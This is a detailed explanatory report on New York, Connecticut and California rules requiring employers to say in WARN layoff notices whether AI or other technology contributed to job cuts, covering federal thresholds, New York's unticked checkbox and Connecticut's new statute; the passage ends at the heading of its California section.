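# State laws that require companies to say when AI is a reason for layoffs

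## How layoff notices work and what the three states added

Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Newsweek, 3 December 2026) reports that three US states, New York, Connecticut and California, require companies to disclose when artificial intelligence is behind a layoff. New York's Department of Labor has required businesses since 2025 to disclose whether their layoffs are related to AI. Connecticut's new AI law adds this disclosure to the layoff notices that employers there already file. California passed a bill, SB 951, requiring employers to give notice when AI is responsible for mass layoffs, relocations or terminations.

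Only New York's and Connecticut's requirements were in force when the article came out. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed California's bill on 30 September 2026, but it had not yet taken effect. Newsweek gives its start date as July 2027, which looks like a mistake. The enacted text, which the legislative tracker GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 951* (2026), sets no start date, and a California law without one normally takes effect the following 1 January, in this case in 2027. A Senate fiscal analysis from May, the California Legislature's *SB 951* (2026), used that date for an earlier version of the bill. The July date may come from another California law, SB 947, which restricts automated decisions about discipline and firing. That law takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to the consultancy Employment Practices Solutions in *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026).

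All three states added their AI disclosure to a notice that employers already had to give. Whether a company has to say anything about AI therefore depends first on the older rules about layoff notices, which build on a federal law from 1988.

### The federal WARN Act

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, or WARN Act, requires larger employers to give 60 days' written notice before they close a site or carry out a mass layoff. Members of Congress had been proposing such laws since 1973, and the act became law without President Ronald Reagan's signature, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2013 primer, *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*. Employers can still cut the jobs, but the notice gives workers two months to look for other work or start retraining, and gives state and local officials the same time to organise help for them. The act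 does not pay for training.

The act covers businesses, including non-profits, that have at least 100 employees, not counting part-timers. It also covers employers with 100 or more workers, part-timers included, who together work at least 4,000 hours a week, excluding overtime. The act counts as part-time anyone who averages under 20 hours a week or has worked for the employer for fewer than 6 of the past 12 months, so a full-time engineer hired in April does not count towards the first threshold in August. The act does not cover ordinary federal, state and local government bodies.

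Notice is due for a plant closing or a mass layoff. The statute, as the US Government Publishing Office (GPO) prints it, defines a plant closing as the shutdown of a single site, or of a facility or operating unit within it, in which at least 50 employees, not counting part-timers, lose their jobs within 30 days. The Labor Department's regulations, in eCFR's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989), define an operating unit broadly enough to include a distinct "specific work function". An insurer that shuts the whole claims-entry department at one office, with 60 people in it, has therefore probably carried out a plant closing, even if 2,000 colleagues in the same building keep their jobs.

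A mass layoff is a large cut without such a shutdown. Within 30 days, at one site, it must take the jobs of either 500 employees, or at least 50 who make up at least 33% of the workforce there. Which of these numbers matters depends on the size of the site:

- Up to about 150 employees, the floor of 50 decides.
- Between about 150 and 1,500, the percentage decides. An office of 1,000 can lay off 329 people without a federal notice and needs one at 330.
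- Above about 1,500, the figure of 500 takes over.

The federal act counts job losses separately at each site, so a company that cuts 40 jobs at each of 25 offices owes no federal notice for any of the 1,000 losses. If several small rounds at the same site within 90 days together cross a threshold, the employer owes notice unless it can show that the rounds had separate and distinct causes and were not an attempt to get around the act. A layoff lasting more than six months counts as a job loss, and so does a cut of more than half in a person's hours for six months running. Resignations, retirements and dismissals for cause do not count, so an employer that lets a department shrink as people leave owes no notice.

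The notice goes to each affected worker, or to the union where there is one, as well as to the state office that helps laid-off workers and the chief elected official of the local government. No copy goes to the federal government, so there is no central source of data on the notices, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2003 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, collected notices from the states and tried to match them with federal layoff statistics. It could tie only 717 of 5,349 notices to a specific closing or mass layoff, and it found 1,257 other events that seemed to require a notice but had none on file. Although these figures are more than twenty years old, they are still a reason for caution about using the notices to compile statistics.

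The notice must contain mostly logistical details. The version for the state gives the address of the site, a contact at the company, and whether the cuts are permanent. It also gives the date of the first departures and the schedule after that, the job titles, and the number of people in each. It names any unions and says whether senior workers may take the jobs of junior ones. The notice does not have to give the reason for the layoff, and neither the act nor its regulations mention AI. An official who receives a notice about 80 customer-service agents learns where they work and when they will leave, but not whether they are losing their jobs because of a chatbot, a lost contract or a bad year.

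Reasons do matter elsewhere in the federal rules, chiefly where an employer wants to be excused from the full 60 days. The act has three main exceptions:

- **Faltering company.** An employer closing a site (the exception does not cover mass layoffs) may give shorter notice if it was seeking money or business that could have kept the site open, and reasonably believed that an announcement would have scared the money or business away.
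- **Unforeseeable business circumstances.** This applies to both closings and mass layoffs, when the employer could not reasonably have foreseen the cause 60 days ahead.
- **Natural disaster.** The layoff must follow directly from a flood, an earthquake or something similar.

In all three cases, the employer must still give as much notice as is practicable and briefly explain why the notice period is short. Separate exemptions cover temporary projects, strikes and lockouts.

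A company that replaces its own staff with software would struggle to use any of these exceptions. The regulations describe an unforeseeable circumstance as something sudden, dramatic and outside the employer's control, and a company controls its own decision to adopt software. A contractor might have a stronger case, because one of the regulations' examples is a principal client unexpectedly ending a major contract. A call-centre operator whose main client switches to an AI system without warning could plausibly argue that it fits this example.

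An employer that gives no notice, or gives it late, owes each affected worker back pay and benefits for the period of the violation. The maximum is 60 days, or half the number of days the person worked there if that is less. A worker who got 20 days' notice can claim for the missing 40. The employer can subtract wages it paid during that period and any payments it had no legal duty to make. An employer that fails to notify the local government also faces a penalty of up to $500 a day, unless it pays the workers what it owes them within three weeks.

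The Labor Department has no power to enforce any of this. Workers, unions and local governments have to sue in federal court, where a judge may reduce what an employer owes if it acted in good faith but may not stop the layoff. These remedies are better suited to employers that give no notice than to those that give notice on time but offer a doubtful reason for the layoffs. Doubtful reasons rarely came up when employers did not have to give a reason.

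### State laws and the choice of the layoff notice

The federal act sets a minimum. Its regulations leave in place any other law that provides more notice or additional rights, and some states have passed laws that lengthen the notice period, cover smaller employers or cover layoffs of fewer than 50 people. New York and California each have such a state WARN law.

California's law, known as Cal-WARN, covers more layoffs than the federal act. The Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 951* (2026), an analysis of the bill for an April hearing, compares the two. Cal-WARN applies at 75 employees instead of 100 and counts part-timers. It also drops the percentage test, so 50 layoffs within 30 days are enough to require notice at a covered site of any size. An office of 1,000 people that lays off 60 must generally give notice under Cal-WARN but not under the federal act.

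California's legislative record also gives the fullest explanation of why lawmakers wanted layoff notices to disclose AI's role. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026), written for a hearing on 1 July, begins by noting that employers were increasingly blaming AI for layoffs in public, but existing law did not require them to identify it as a cause in their notices. The bill's author, state senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, argued that without this information, government can respond only after workers have lost their livelihoods.

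Public statements are a poor substitute for a filing. The committee cites a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers by the job-search site Resume.org, in which 59% admitted to emphasising AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders." A layoff notice goes to the agency that will help the workers and is not written for investors. Employers already have to send it, normally 60 days before the jobs go, and it already identifies the site and the job titles. Adding one more item takes little work and gives the agency the information while there is still time to act on it. The added item may still be untrue, because the employer is explaining its own decision.

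Reyes's bill originally set up a separate notice system, modelled on Cal-WARN but with its own definitions of employer and worker. Business groups asked in April for closer alignment with the existing law, and by July the Assembly committee had also seen a problem with separate systems. It gave the example of a community college district that replaces staff with AI. The district would have had to send one kind of notice to its independent contractors and another to its full-time employees, with copies to different local officials. Reyes agreed to move the layoff provisions into Cal-WARN. The law firm Littler notes in *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) that the final law does not change Cal-WARN's coverage thresholds, 60-day period or penalties.

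Because the AI disclosure is part of the existing layoff notice, it has all the same limits. A company whose layoff is too small or too scattered to require a notice doesn't have to say anything about AI.

New York's Department of Labor added a question about AI to the form that employers fill in when they file a notice under the state's WARN law. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has required employers that send its Labor Department a federal WARN notice to say whether the job cuts are "related to the employer's use of artificial intelligence or another technological change", as quoted by the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026). California will require Cal-WARN notices to include extra details about the jobs and the technology when AI or other automation caused the cuts "in whole or in substantial part".

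## New York's question on the layoff form and the answers so far

New York was the first state to ask employers about AI when they file a layoff notice, and it has by far the longest record of answers. In about the first year, 162 employers filed notices, and none reported that AI or any other technology had contributed to its layoffs. Either technology had little to do with large layoffs in New York, or employers left it out. Some evidence supports the first explanation, but the second is hard to dismiss because the question is vague and a wrong answer has few consequences for an employer.

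### From the governor's proposal to a changed form

Governor Kathy Hochul announced in her annual State of the State address on 14 January 2025 that she would direct New York's Department of Labor to amend the regulations under the state's WARN law. Employers would have to disclose in their WARN notices whether layoffs were related to their use of AI, according to Littler's *Governor Hochul Seeks To Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements* (2025). Employers whose mass layoffs resulted from AI would also have to give the workers access to training programmes and support, according to *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act* (2025), a summary by SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals.

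Labor Commissioner Roberta Reardon wanted the data. She told Bloomberg Law in an interview for *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) that the data would be "coming from the employer, not just somebody making it up", and that the department could use it to advise workers on what skills to learn. She acknowledged that defining an AI-related layoff would be a challenge. The department had not set a date for the change, and K&L Gates' *New York Proposal to Protect Workers Displaced by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still reported no timeline on 20 February.

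Weeks later, in March 2025, the department added a checkbox to the form on which employers file their notices. Few people noticed until 12 June, when Bloomberg's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) reported the change. *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose When Layoffs Are*, from the entertainment-news site TheWrap, then wrongly called it a "new law" covering layoffs of 50 or more workers. The legislature had passed no such law, and a layoff of 25 workers can be enough to require a notice.

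New York seems to have dropped the training duty. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, by employment lawyers Gutstein and Uddin (2025), describes an update that adds a disclosure and leaves employers' other notice obligations unchanged.

### Which layoffs bring up the question

New York's WARN law applies to private businesses with 50 or more full-time employees in the state, half the federal figure. Gutstein and Uddin list the events that require a notice if they happen within 30 days:

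- a closing that costs at least 25 people their jobs;
- a layoff of at least 25 full-time employees who make up at least 33% of the site's workforce;
- a layoff of at least 250 full-time employees, whatever their share of the site.

Layoffs count only if they last more than six months. Certain relocations and deep cuts in working hours also require a notice. Employers must give 90 days' notice, compared with 60 under federal law. A company whose first workers leave on 1 October therefore has to file by 3 July.

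As under the federal act, the number of layoffs that triggers a notice depends on the size of the site. For sites with up to about 75 employees, the threshold is 25 layoffs. Between about 75 and 757 employees, it is 33% of the workforce, so an office of 300 can lay off 98 people without filing a notice. Above that, it is 250 layoffs. An office of 1,000 can therefore lay off 249 people in New York without a notice, compared with 329 under the federal act and 49 under California's law.

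The New York State Department of Labor (2023) revised the regulations two years before it added the AI question, and they close some of the gaps. Employers must count remote staff who are based at the site, which matters for office jobs that AI could affect. As under the federal act, they must also add together small rounds of layoffs within 90 days. But the regulations exclude self-employed consultants and contract staff employed by another company. A publisher that replaces 60 freelance translators with software does not have to give notice for them.

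### Filling in the form

New York's Department of Labor launched an online portal for WARN notices in May 2023 and "strongly encouraged" employers to use it, according to *New York State Department of Labor Releases Updated NYS WARN Act Regulations* (2023), a post on Law and the Workplace, the law firm Proskauer's employment-law blog. The revised regulations then required employers to file electronically in whatever manner the department sets, unless it approves another method.

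The form is long even without the AI question. The employer gives its legal name, the address of each affected site, a contact person and details of any union. It also lists every worker it plans to lay off, with their home address, telephone number, job title and workplace, how it pays them and whether they work full-time. It says when the workers will leave and whether the cuts are permanent, and attaches a sample of the notice it sent them.

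The question added in 2025 is about "technological innovation or automation". Only employers that tick the box go on to a second screen, where they say which technology they mean. Entrepreneur gives AI and robots as examples of the choices, and Gutstein and Uddin mention AI, "robotic processes" and automation. No employer in New York's records has ticked the first box, so none has reported layoffs due to any kind of automation, including warehouse robots and ordinary office software.

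Published accounts of the form disagree on how strong the link between the technology and the layoffs must be. Gutstein and Uddin write that employers must say whether the job losses are "related to" technological innovation or automation, while TheWrap says employers tick the box if the cuts are "due to" it. In National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026), lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth write that the department asks whether technology "contributed" to the layoffs, but add that employers may still wonder whether technology must be the sole reason or only a contributing factor. A company that cut 100 jobs mainly because sales fell, and partly because new software made some staff unnecessary, would have to tick the box under the loosest of these readings and could leave it empty under the strictest.

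Laid-off workers do not necessarily learn their employer's answer. *Section 921-2.3* of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations has separate lists of what employers must tell the department, the workers, their unions, and local officials. The last three lists do not include a reason for the layoff. Employers must also give workers any other information "relevant to the separation", but the examples are severance pay, help for people who lose their jobs, and the length of a temporary layoff. A bookkeeper replaced by an AI system will be told when the job ends and how to claim unemployment insurance, but might not be told that AI was a reason for the layoff.

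The public can look up notices on the department's online dashboard. Hudson Valley Post's *Every New York Company Cutting Jobs So Far In 2026* (2026), a list compiled from the dashboard, gives each company's name and location, the number of workers, whether the cuts are permanent, and the date, but not the reason for the layoffs. The press has still reported how many employers ticked the box and named a few that did not.

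### Whether employers must answer, and answer truthfully

Lawyers disagree about how binding the question is. Gutstein and Uddin call the checkbox mandatory. The National Law Review article points out that the state never amended its WARN statute to include the question, so employers may doubt whether they have to answer it. A later bill, introduced by state senator Jeremy Cooney in January 2026, supports the point about the statute. The New York State Senate's *Artificial intelligence workforce impact transparency act* (2026) would add an AI disclosure to the WARN law, and its findings state that the existing law does not identify whether job losses are linked to automation or AI.

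Hochul planned to amend the department's regulations rather than the statute, but the department seems to have changed only its form. *New York State Updates* (Sugar, 2025), a short note from the Sugar Law Center for Economic & Social Justice, says the new requirement comes from amendments to the reporting form. Bloomberg also describes a checkbox added to a form.

The department may not have needed to change the regulations. They list 14 items that a notice to the labour commissioner must contain. The first 13 do not concern technology or the reason for the layoffs, but the last is "Any additional information required by the commissioner," which is broad enough to cover a question about AI. The better reading is therefore that employers have to answer, even though neither the statute nor the regulations mention AI. The department could remove most of the doubt by saying so in published guidance.

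It may be hard to tell whether an employer has answered the question. The National Law Review article describes a single box that employers mark if technology played a part. If that is right, an employer might leave the box empty because it meant "no", because it thought the question was optional, or because its lawyer skipped it. Separate boxes for "yes" and "no" would at least let readers tell a "no" from a skipped question.

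A wrong answer has few clear consequences. The regulations require the person who signs the notice to have authority to bind the employer and to attest that all the information in it is true. But the penalties, as under the federal act, are for failing to give notice. The New York State Senate's *Civil penalty* sets a fine of up to $500 a day, and its *Violation; liability* provides for back pay and benefits for the workers. A worker who got the full 90 days' notice would struggle to base a claim on an empty box in the separate document sent to the department.

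The department could argue that a notice with a false answer does not meet the regulations and so does not count as notice, but that would be hard to argue against an employer that filed on time and got everything else right. Truthfulness matters more once an employer has committed a violation. If the violation was in good faith, the commissioner can reduce what the employer owes, and one factor in that decision is whether the employer answered the department's inquiries truthfully. New York's penal law also makes it a crime to file a document with a public office knowing that it contains a false statement. But a prosecutor would have to prove that the signer knew technology had contributed to the layoffs, which is harder when the form's question is vague.

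### The filings since March 2025

The first counts appeared in February 2026. HR Grapevine, a human-resources trade publication, reported in *WARN filings* (11 February 2026) that more than 160 companies had filed notices since March 2025 and none had cited AI or automation. Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* gives totals of more than 750 notices from 162 employers, affecting nearly 28,300 workers, or about 38 per notice and 175 per employer. Employers must file a notice for each affected site, so the 750 notices represent far fewer than 750 decisions to cut jobs.

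HR Grapevine names Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley among the companies. All three had discussed adopting AI tools, and none selected "technological innovation or automation" on the form.

On 18 May 2026, the National Law Review article still reported that more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had cited AI or automation. The number had hardly changed in three months, which suggests that the article relied on the February data. Giella's *Newsweek* article of 3 December also reports no such notices, but only for "the year since New York made the change." It seems to repeat the first-year result rather than update it.

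The finding that no employer had ticked the box is well supported up to about February 2026 and less certain after that. The published counts do not cover the summer and autumn, although no report of a ticked box seems to have surfaced by early December.

### Why no employer ticked the box

The simplest explanation is that technology did not cause these layoffs. Employers gave other reasons in their notices, including economic conditions, lost contracts, bankruptcy, the sale of the business and relocation. An August 2025 survey of firms in New York and northern New Jersey, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on its blog, Liberty Street Economics, supports this explanation. Many more firms were using AI than a year earlier, but very few reported layoffs because of it. Firms were more likely to retrain staff, and some were hiring fewer people. The survey is useful evidence because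 companies could answer it without risking being named in the news.

Honest answers could plausibly have produced a zero if "very few" employers had layoffs involving technology, but not if such layoffs were even moderately common. If technology contributes to layoffs at 1 in 100 employers that file, and all of them answer truthfully, the chance that none of 162 would tick the box is about 20% (0.99 to the power of 162). At 1 in 50 the chance falls to about 4%, and at 1 in 20 to well under 0.1%. These figures treat the employers as independent of one another, which is only roughly true. Announcements elsewhere suggest that such layoffs were not so rare. Employers across the US blamed AI for 54,694 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2025, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, though its count depends on what companies chose to say.

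AI could also be eliminating jobs in ways that do not require a notice. *State warns AI poses threat to office jobs mostly held by women* (LaMantia, 2026) reports on an August meeting with Hochul where Molly Kinder, co-chair of the governor's FutureWorks Commission, said that office jobs could disappear one or two at a time rather than all at once, as when a factory closes. If Kinder is right, the zero could be accurate but still be a poor measure of AI's effect on employment in New York. The firms in the Fed survey that cut back on hiring would not have to file a notice either.

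Amazon comes closest to blaming AI for layoffs in public but not on the form. In 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that the company expected generative AI to "reduce our total corporate workforce" over the next few years, according to a newsletter from the New York City Comptroller (2025). That autumn Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts and blamed AI for them, according to Bloomberg's *Job Cuts From Amazon to Target Flash Warning for US Labor Market* (2025).

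This evidence of concealment is weaker than it looks. Jassy's statement was a forecast about the whole company, and the sentence about blame is Bloomberg's summary, not a quotation from Amazon. A few days before Bloomberg published that summary, Jassy told investors that the cuts were about the company's culture and not really about AI, at least not yet. Amazon's empty box is consistent with that explanation. The evidence on the two banks is even weaker, since a company can discuss AI tools without laying anyone off because of them.

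It is also possible that technology contributed to some of the layoffs and employers did not report it. One obvious possible reason is that the question is vague. When Gutstein and Uddin wrote in August 2025, the Department of Labor had given no definitive guidance on what it meant by "artificial intelligence" or "robotic process." An employer could reasonably wonder whether a new payroll program, or a chatbot run by an outside contractor, counts as technological innovation. The National Law Review article suggests that some employers may have decided that their use of AI fell outside the category.

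But if vague wording were the only problem, some cautious employers would have ticked the box unnecessarily, especially since the person signing has to vouch for the answer. No employer ticked it, which suggests that they also had a reason to prefer leaving it empty.

Employers can more easily justify leaving the box empty when a layoff has several causes. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who supports using WARN notices to track AI layoffs, told Bloomberg Law that it is hard to attribute the loss of a single job to AI when market conditions and other factors also play a part. For example, an insurer with 80 claims clerks in one office might install software that handles routine claims, then lose a large client six months later and lay off 40 clerks. It might have laid off 25 if it had kept the old software, and perhaps none if it had kept the client. The insurer should tick the box if the test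 is whether technology contributed to the layoffs, but if the test is whether they were due to technology, its lawyers can point to the lost client. No direct evidence shows how often this happened in New York, but few large layoffs have a single cause, and employers did cite contract losses among their reasons.

The evidence that companies risk their reputations by disclosing AI layoffs is mostly the opinion of people who advise employers. *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025), published by the HR software company Onwards HR, excerpts a Bloomberg interview in which its chief executive, Sarah Rodehorst, warned of "real reputational risk" in attributing a layoff to AI. Mark Girouard, an employment lawyer in Minnesota, expected the disclosure to put public pressure on companies to retrain workers instead of laying them off. That pressure would also give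 companies a reason not to disclose.

This seems at odds with the Resume.org survey, in which most hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI because stakeholders responded better to it. The two are consistent if companies want different things from different audiences. An investor may take a general remark about AI as a sign of good management. On New York's form, a company that ticks the box attributes specific job losses to technology, and an authorised person has to sign the form as true. The company gains nothing from ticking the box, and the first employer to do so would probably make the news for that alone. Some companies may also exaggerate AI's role in public and then answer accurately on the form, so a mismatch between the two statements does not show which is wrong.

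Weak enforcement would make it easier to give in to such incentives. Before the department changed the form, two New York lawyers at Jackson Lewis expected strong enforcement. Michael Jakowsky said the department's WARN staff were among the most thorough in the country, and that they often ask employers for more information and sometimes audit them. His colleague Felice Ekelman thought this could discourage employers from hiding AI's role behind a more innocent reason such as cost-cutting, because officials could presumably interview the workers. Every notice includes the workers' telephone numbers and job titles, so the department has the means to interview them.

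It is unclear whether the department has used them for this purpose. The National Law Review article, which looks back on the first year, mentions no employer that the department questioned about an empty box. Auditing an empty box would also be harder than an ordinary WARN case, where officials can compare dates and headcounts. They would need evidence of why managers cut those particular jobs, and Gutstein and Uddin advise employers to document these decisions. The lack of a clear penalty further reduces an employer's risk in leaving the box empty.

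Layoffs in which AI was clearly the main cause were probably rare among the employers that filed in the first year. The Fed survey supports this, and hiding many such layoffs would have taken many false answers. But the zero is poor evidence that there were no layoffs in which technology was one cause among several. In those cases, employers tend to leave the box empty because the causal test is unclear, they have a reason to avoid attention, and they face little risk of punishment.

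Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer and chief executive of Guardian HR, blames the lack of guidance. Until the state makes clear what counts and whether employers must answer, he told Giella, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." *Newsweek* asked Hochul for comment, but the article includes no reply. Her FutureWorks Commission was due to make recommendations in the autumn, in time for her policy proposals of January 2027. In August Hochul said those proposals would address how workers can learn to use AI or train for jobs it is less likely to replace. LaMantia's report mentions no plan to change the form.

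Cooney's bill would address several of the criticisms. Employers would have to state whether the job losses resulted "in whole or in part" from AI, automation or machine-based processes that had replaced the workers' duties or materially altered them. As far as they knew, they would also estimate the percentage of positions affected and briefly describe the technology. The department would publish quarterly summaries by sector and location, and a two-year pilot programme would check whether employers complied and how accurate the data were. The "in part" wording would cover the insurer that lost a client, and the statute would make clear that employers must answer. The bill does not add a penalty for a false statement. The legislature has since passed a separate bill that would require annual reports on AI and jobs, and in late August its sponsors were urging Hochul to sign it.

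## Connecticut's yes-or-no statement to the Labor Department

Connecticut wrote its question about AI into law, unlike New York, which added one to a form and left its WARN statute unchanged. Since 1 October 2026, any employer that serves a federal WARN notice on Connecticut's Labor Department must also say whether the job losses are "related to the employer's use of artificial intelligence or another technological change". Employers in Connecticut clearly have to answer, while lawyers still dispute whether those in New York do. But a "yes" can mean several different things, and Connecticut's law sets no specific penalty for a missing or false answer.

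### Two sentences in a 74-page act

The rule is section 26 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), also known as Public Act 26-15 or Senate Bill 5. Most of the act covers other subjects, including companion chatbots, whistleblowers at companies that train the largest AI models, and children's use of social media. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) lists 39 sections, one of them on layoff notices.

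The state Senate passed the bill on 21 April 2026 and the House on 1 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act Concerning Online Safety (Substitute Senate Bill No. 5)*. Governor Ned Lamont signed it on 27 May, the date given on the last page of the act and in the law firm FordHarrison's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Transparency Requirements for Employers* (2026). Giella puts the signing in June.

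Her *Newsweek* article also gives October 2026 as the date the act takes effect, including the duty to tell job applicants when a company uses AI in hiring. That date is right for layoff notices but a year too early for the main hiring duties. The hiring sections formally took effect on 1 October 2026, but they apply only to employers that deploy the technology on or after 1 October 2027. The mistake is easy to make because the legislature's research office gives only the 2026 date for these sections in its summary for businesses, *2026 Acts Affecting Business and Jobs* (Leser, 2026). Nixon Peabody's law firm alert, *Connecticut's new AI legislation* (2026), correctly distinguishes the two dates.

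### Which employers have to answer

Lamont said that states can "no longer wait for Washington, D.C., to do the right thing", Giella reports. But federal law still determines which employers the layoff rule covers. Connecticut has no state WARN law with lower thresholds, so employers have to answer the question only when they give notice under the federal act. A company with 90 full-time employees and no part-timers can replace 60 of them with software without having to answer. Because section 26 refers to the federal statute "as amended from time to time", more employers in Connecticut would have to answer if Congress lowered the federal thresholds.

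The duty falls on an employer that "serves" a notice. Read literally, section 26 does not cover an employer that breaks federal law by sending no notice. The duty also depends on the date of the notice, not the date of the layoffs. An employer that gave notice on 30 September 2026 of layoffs on 29 November did not have to say anything about AI, but it would have had to if it had given notice a day later.

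Connecticut's disclosure requirement probably applies to plant closings, although the act refers only to "layoffs" and federal notices cover both. Section 26 covers whatever layoffs are the subject of the federal notice, and people who lose their jobs in a closing are laid off in the ordinary sense. An employer that is shutting a site would therefore have only a weak argument that the question does not apply to it. Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green also treat the disclosure as required for both layoffs and closings in Workforce Bulletin's *Connecticut Joins Growing Number of States Regulating Workplace AI*.

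Connecticut employers must disclose "whether" the layoffs are related to technology, so they have to say "no" if the layoffs are unrelated. On New York's form, an empty box can be taken as a "no".

### What counts as a "yes"

The causal test, "related to", is loose. Suppose a larger version of the earlier insurer laid off 100 of the 200 people at its office after installing claims software and losing a client. These layoffs would require a federal notice, and the insurer would have to answer "yes" in Connecticut because the software contributed to them, even if the lost client was the immediate reason. The Epstein Becker Green lawyers also understand the test as covering technology that was a contributing factor. But some summaries make the test sound stricter. *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (Scace, 2026), written for the human-resources publisher Brightmine, describes the question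 as whether the layoffs are "the result of" technology. An insurer that relied on this summary might blame the lost client and answer "no".

Read literally, the words also cover layoffs in which software did not take over anyone's work. A company might cut 80 marketing jobs to pay for a new AI system in its warehouses. Another might cut 60 jobs because sales have fallen, and use an AI tool to rank its staff and choose whom to lay off. In both cases the layoffs are arguably related to the employer's use of AI. Section 26 does not exclude the second case, though lawmakers probably did not have it in mind, because other sections of the act deal with AI in decisions about individual employees.

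The act defines artificial intelligence as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as content, predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. A customer-service chatbot and a model that forecasts demand both fit this definition. A payroll program that only applies fixed rules probably does not, because it infers nothing.

The line between AI and ordinary software hardly matters under section 26, because "another technological change" also requires a "yes". An employer that replaces payroll clerks with the fixed-rule program cannot answer "no" just because the program is not AI. But a "yes" does not show that AI was involved, since a warehouse that replaces workers with conveyor belts gives the same answer as a law firm that replaces paralegals with a chatbot.

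The act does not define "technological change", and it is unclear whose change counts. If the words "the employer's use of" apply to both AI and technological change, employers need to consider only technology they use themselves. If they apply only to AI, a technological change at another company could count too. For example, a call-centre operator might lay off 200 people because its main client has switched to an AI system. The operator does not use the system, so it would answer "no" on the first reading and "yes" on the second.

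The second reading is slightly more grammatical, since companies do not normally "use" a change. But the word "another" implies that the employer's use of AI is one example of a technological change, which suggests that lawmakers were thinking of changes the employer makes. The official summaries repeat the wording almost exactly, so they do not settle the question. The Labor Department could settle it in guidance, and the answer would matter a good deal to contractors.

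Each employer also gives one answer for all the layoffs in a notice. Suppose a bank closes a back office of 90 people, moves 80 of the jobs to another state and replaces the other 10 people with software. The bank has to answer "yes", but section 26 does not require it to say that technology replaced only 10 of the 90. Adding up the jobs in all the "yes" notices would therefore overstate the number that technology eliminated, even if every employer answered honestly.

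### Who sees the answer, and what happens if it is missing or false

Section 26 requires employers to give the answer only to the Labor Department, not to workers, unions or local officials, and it does not require the department to publish or count the answers. The law firm Paul Hastings describes the disclosure as additional information in the WARN notice itself. If so, an employer that sends the same letter to the state and to its workers would be telling both. If the employer answers on a separate form, workers might never see it.

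Another part of the act requires the Labor Department, from 1 January 2027, to tell everyone who claims unemployment benefits about the Connecticut AI Academy, a state programme of online courses. That includes a roofer whose employer ran out of work as well as a bookkeeper who lost her job to software. These workers won't necessarily learn what their employers told the department about the layoffs.

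Section 26 sets no penalty, although other parts of the act do. A company that trains the largest AI models can owe up to $1,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules. Breaking the rules on AI in hiring is an unfair trade practice, which the state's attorney general can sue over. Neither provision covers layoff notices. The federal WARN Act does not penalize a company for leaving out AI either, because a federal notice is complete without any mention of it.

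A deliberate lie could still be a crime under Connecticut's general false-statement law, which covers written falsehoods meant to mislead a public servant. But the law applies only if the person was under oath or was filling in a form with a legally authorised warning that false statements are punishable. An ordinary business letter has no such warning, so the legal risk of a false answer may depend on what the department asks employers to sign.

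### The department's instructions and the first two months

Shipman & Goodwin's *AI Bill Passes General Assembly* points out that the act leaves the "form and manner" of the disclosure to the labor commissioner. The commissioner could probably use this power to add separate boxes for AI and other technology, which would make the answers much more useful. Asking for the name of the software or the number of jobs it replaced would be harder to justify, since the act requires employers to disclose only "whether" the layoffs are related to technology.

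The Connecticut Department of Labor does not seem to have used this power yet. In late November 2026, its *WARN* page still told employers to email or mail a signed letter on company letterhead to the unit that helps laid-off workers. The page listed what the letter should include, such as the site, dates, number of workers and a contact person, but did not mention AI. No separate form or guidance on the AI question seems to have appeared by early December.

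The safer course is for an employer to answer now, because the duty to disclose has been in force since 1 October and adding a sentence to the letter is easy. An employer could still argue that it has nothing to comply with until the commissioner chooses a form. The Epstein Becker Green lawyers, who were still waiting for further guidance when they wrote, advise employers to consider the reasons for their layoffs.

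Without a form, employers can also choose their own words. One might write that the layoffs are "unrelated to technology" and another that technology "was not the primary driver". The second answer leaves the question open, because technology could still have been a secondary reason. The department would have to ask the employer or decide for itself how to record the answer.

No notice that answers the question seems to have come to public attention so far. This is weak evidence of how employers are responding, because the rule has been in force for only two months and employers may have answered in letters that nobody has reported on. The department publishes a list of WARN notices, but section 26 does not require the list to include the AI answers.

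Before the bill passed, Labor Commissioner Danté Bartolomeo (2026), in *March 4, 2026 General Law Committee, SB 5*, neither supported nor opposed the layoff question, but wanted to be sure it would not cost the department more money. The version before the committee would also have required the department to set up a research hub to track AI's effects on the state's workforce. Bartolomeo said the department lacked the staff and expertise for the hub and would need to hire an economist and a research analyst.

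The Senate later removed the hub from the bill. It added a study of AI's effects on the state's workforce and assigned it to the Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy at the University of Connecticut. The layoff answers could be useful to the study, but the act no longer requires the Labor Department to analyse them.

Business groups seem to have given the question little attention. The Connecticut Business & Industry Association's *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026) objects in detail to the rules on hiring tools, chatbots and whistleblowers but does not mention layoff notices. Business groups may not have thought it worth opposing a requirement to write one sentence, with no penalty.

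Some employers may not know that the duty exists. CBIA's *New Workplace Laws Take Effect Oct. 1* (2026), a guide written by an outside human-resources adviser and published in September, covers pay transparency, lactation breaks and AI in hiring but omits the layoff question. An employer that relied on this guide and the department's web page could send a WARN notice without learning that it had to say anything about AI.

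## California's SB 951 and what a notice must contain

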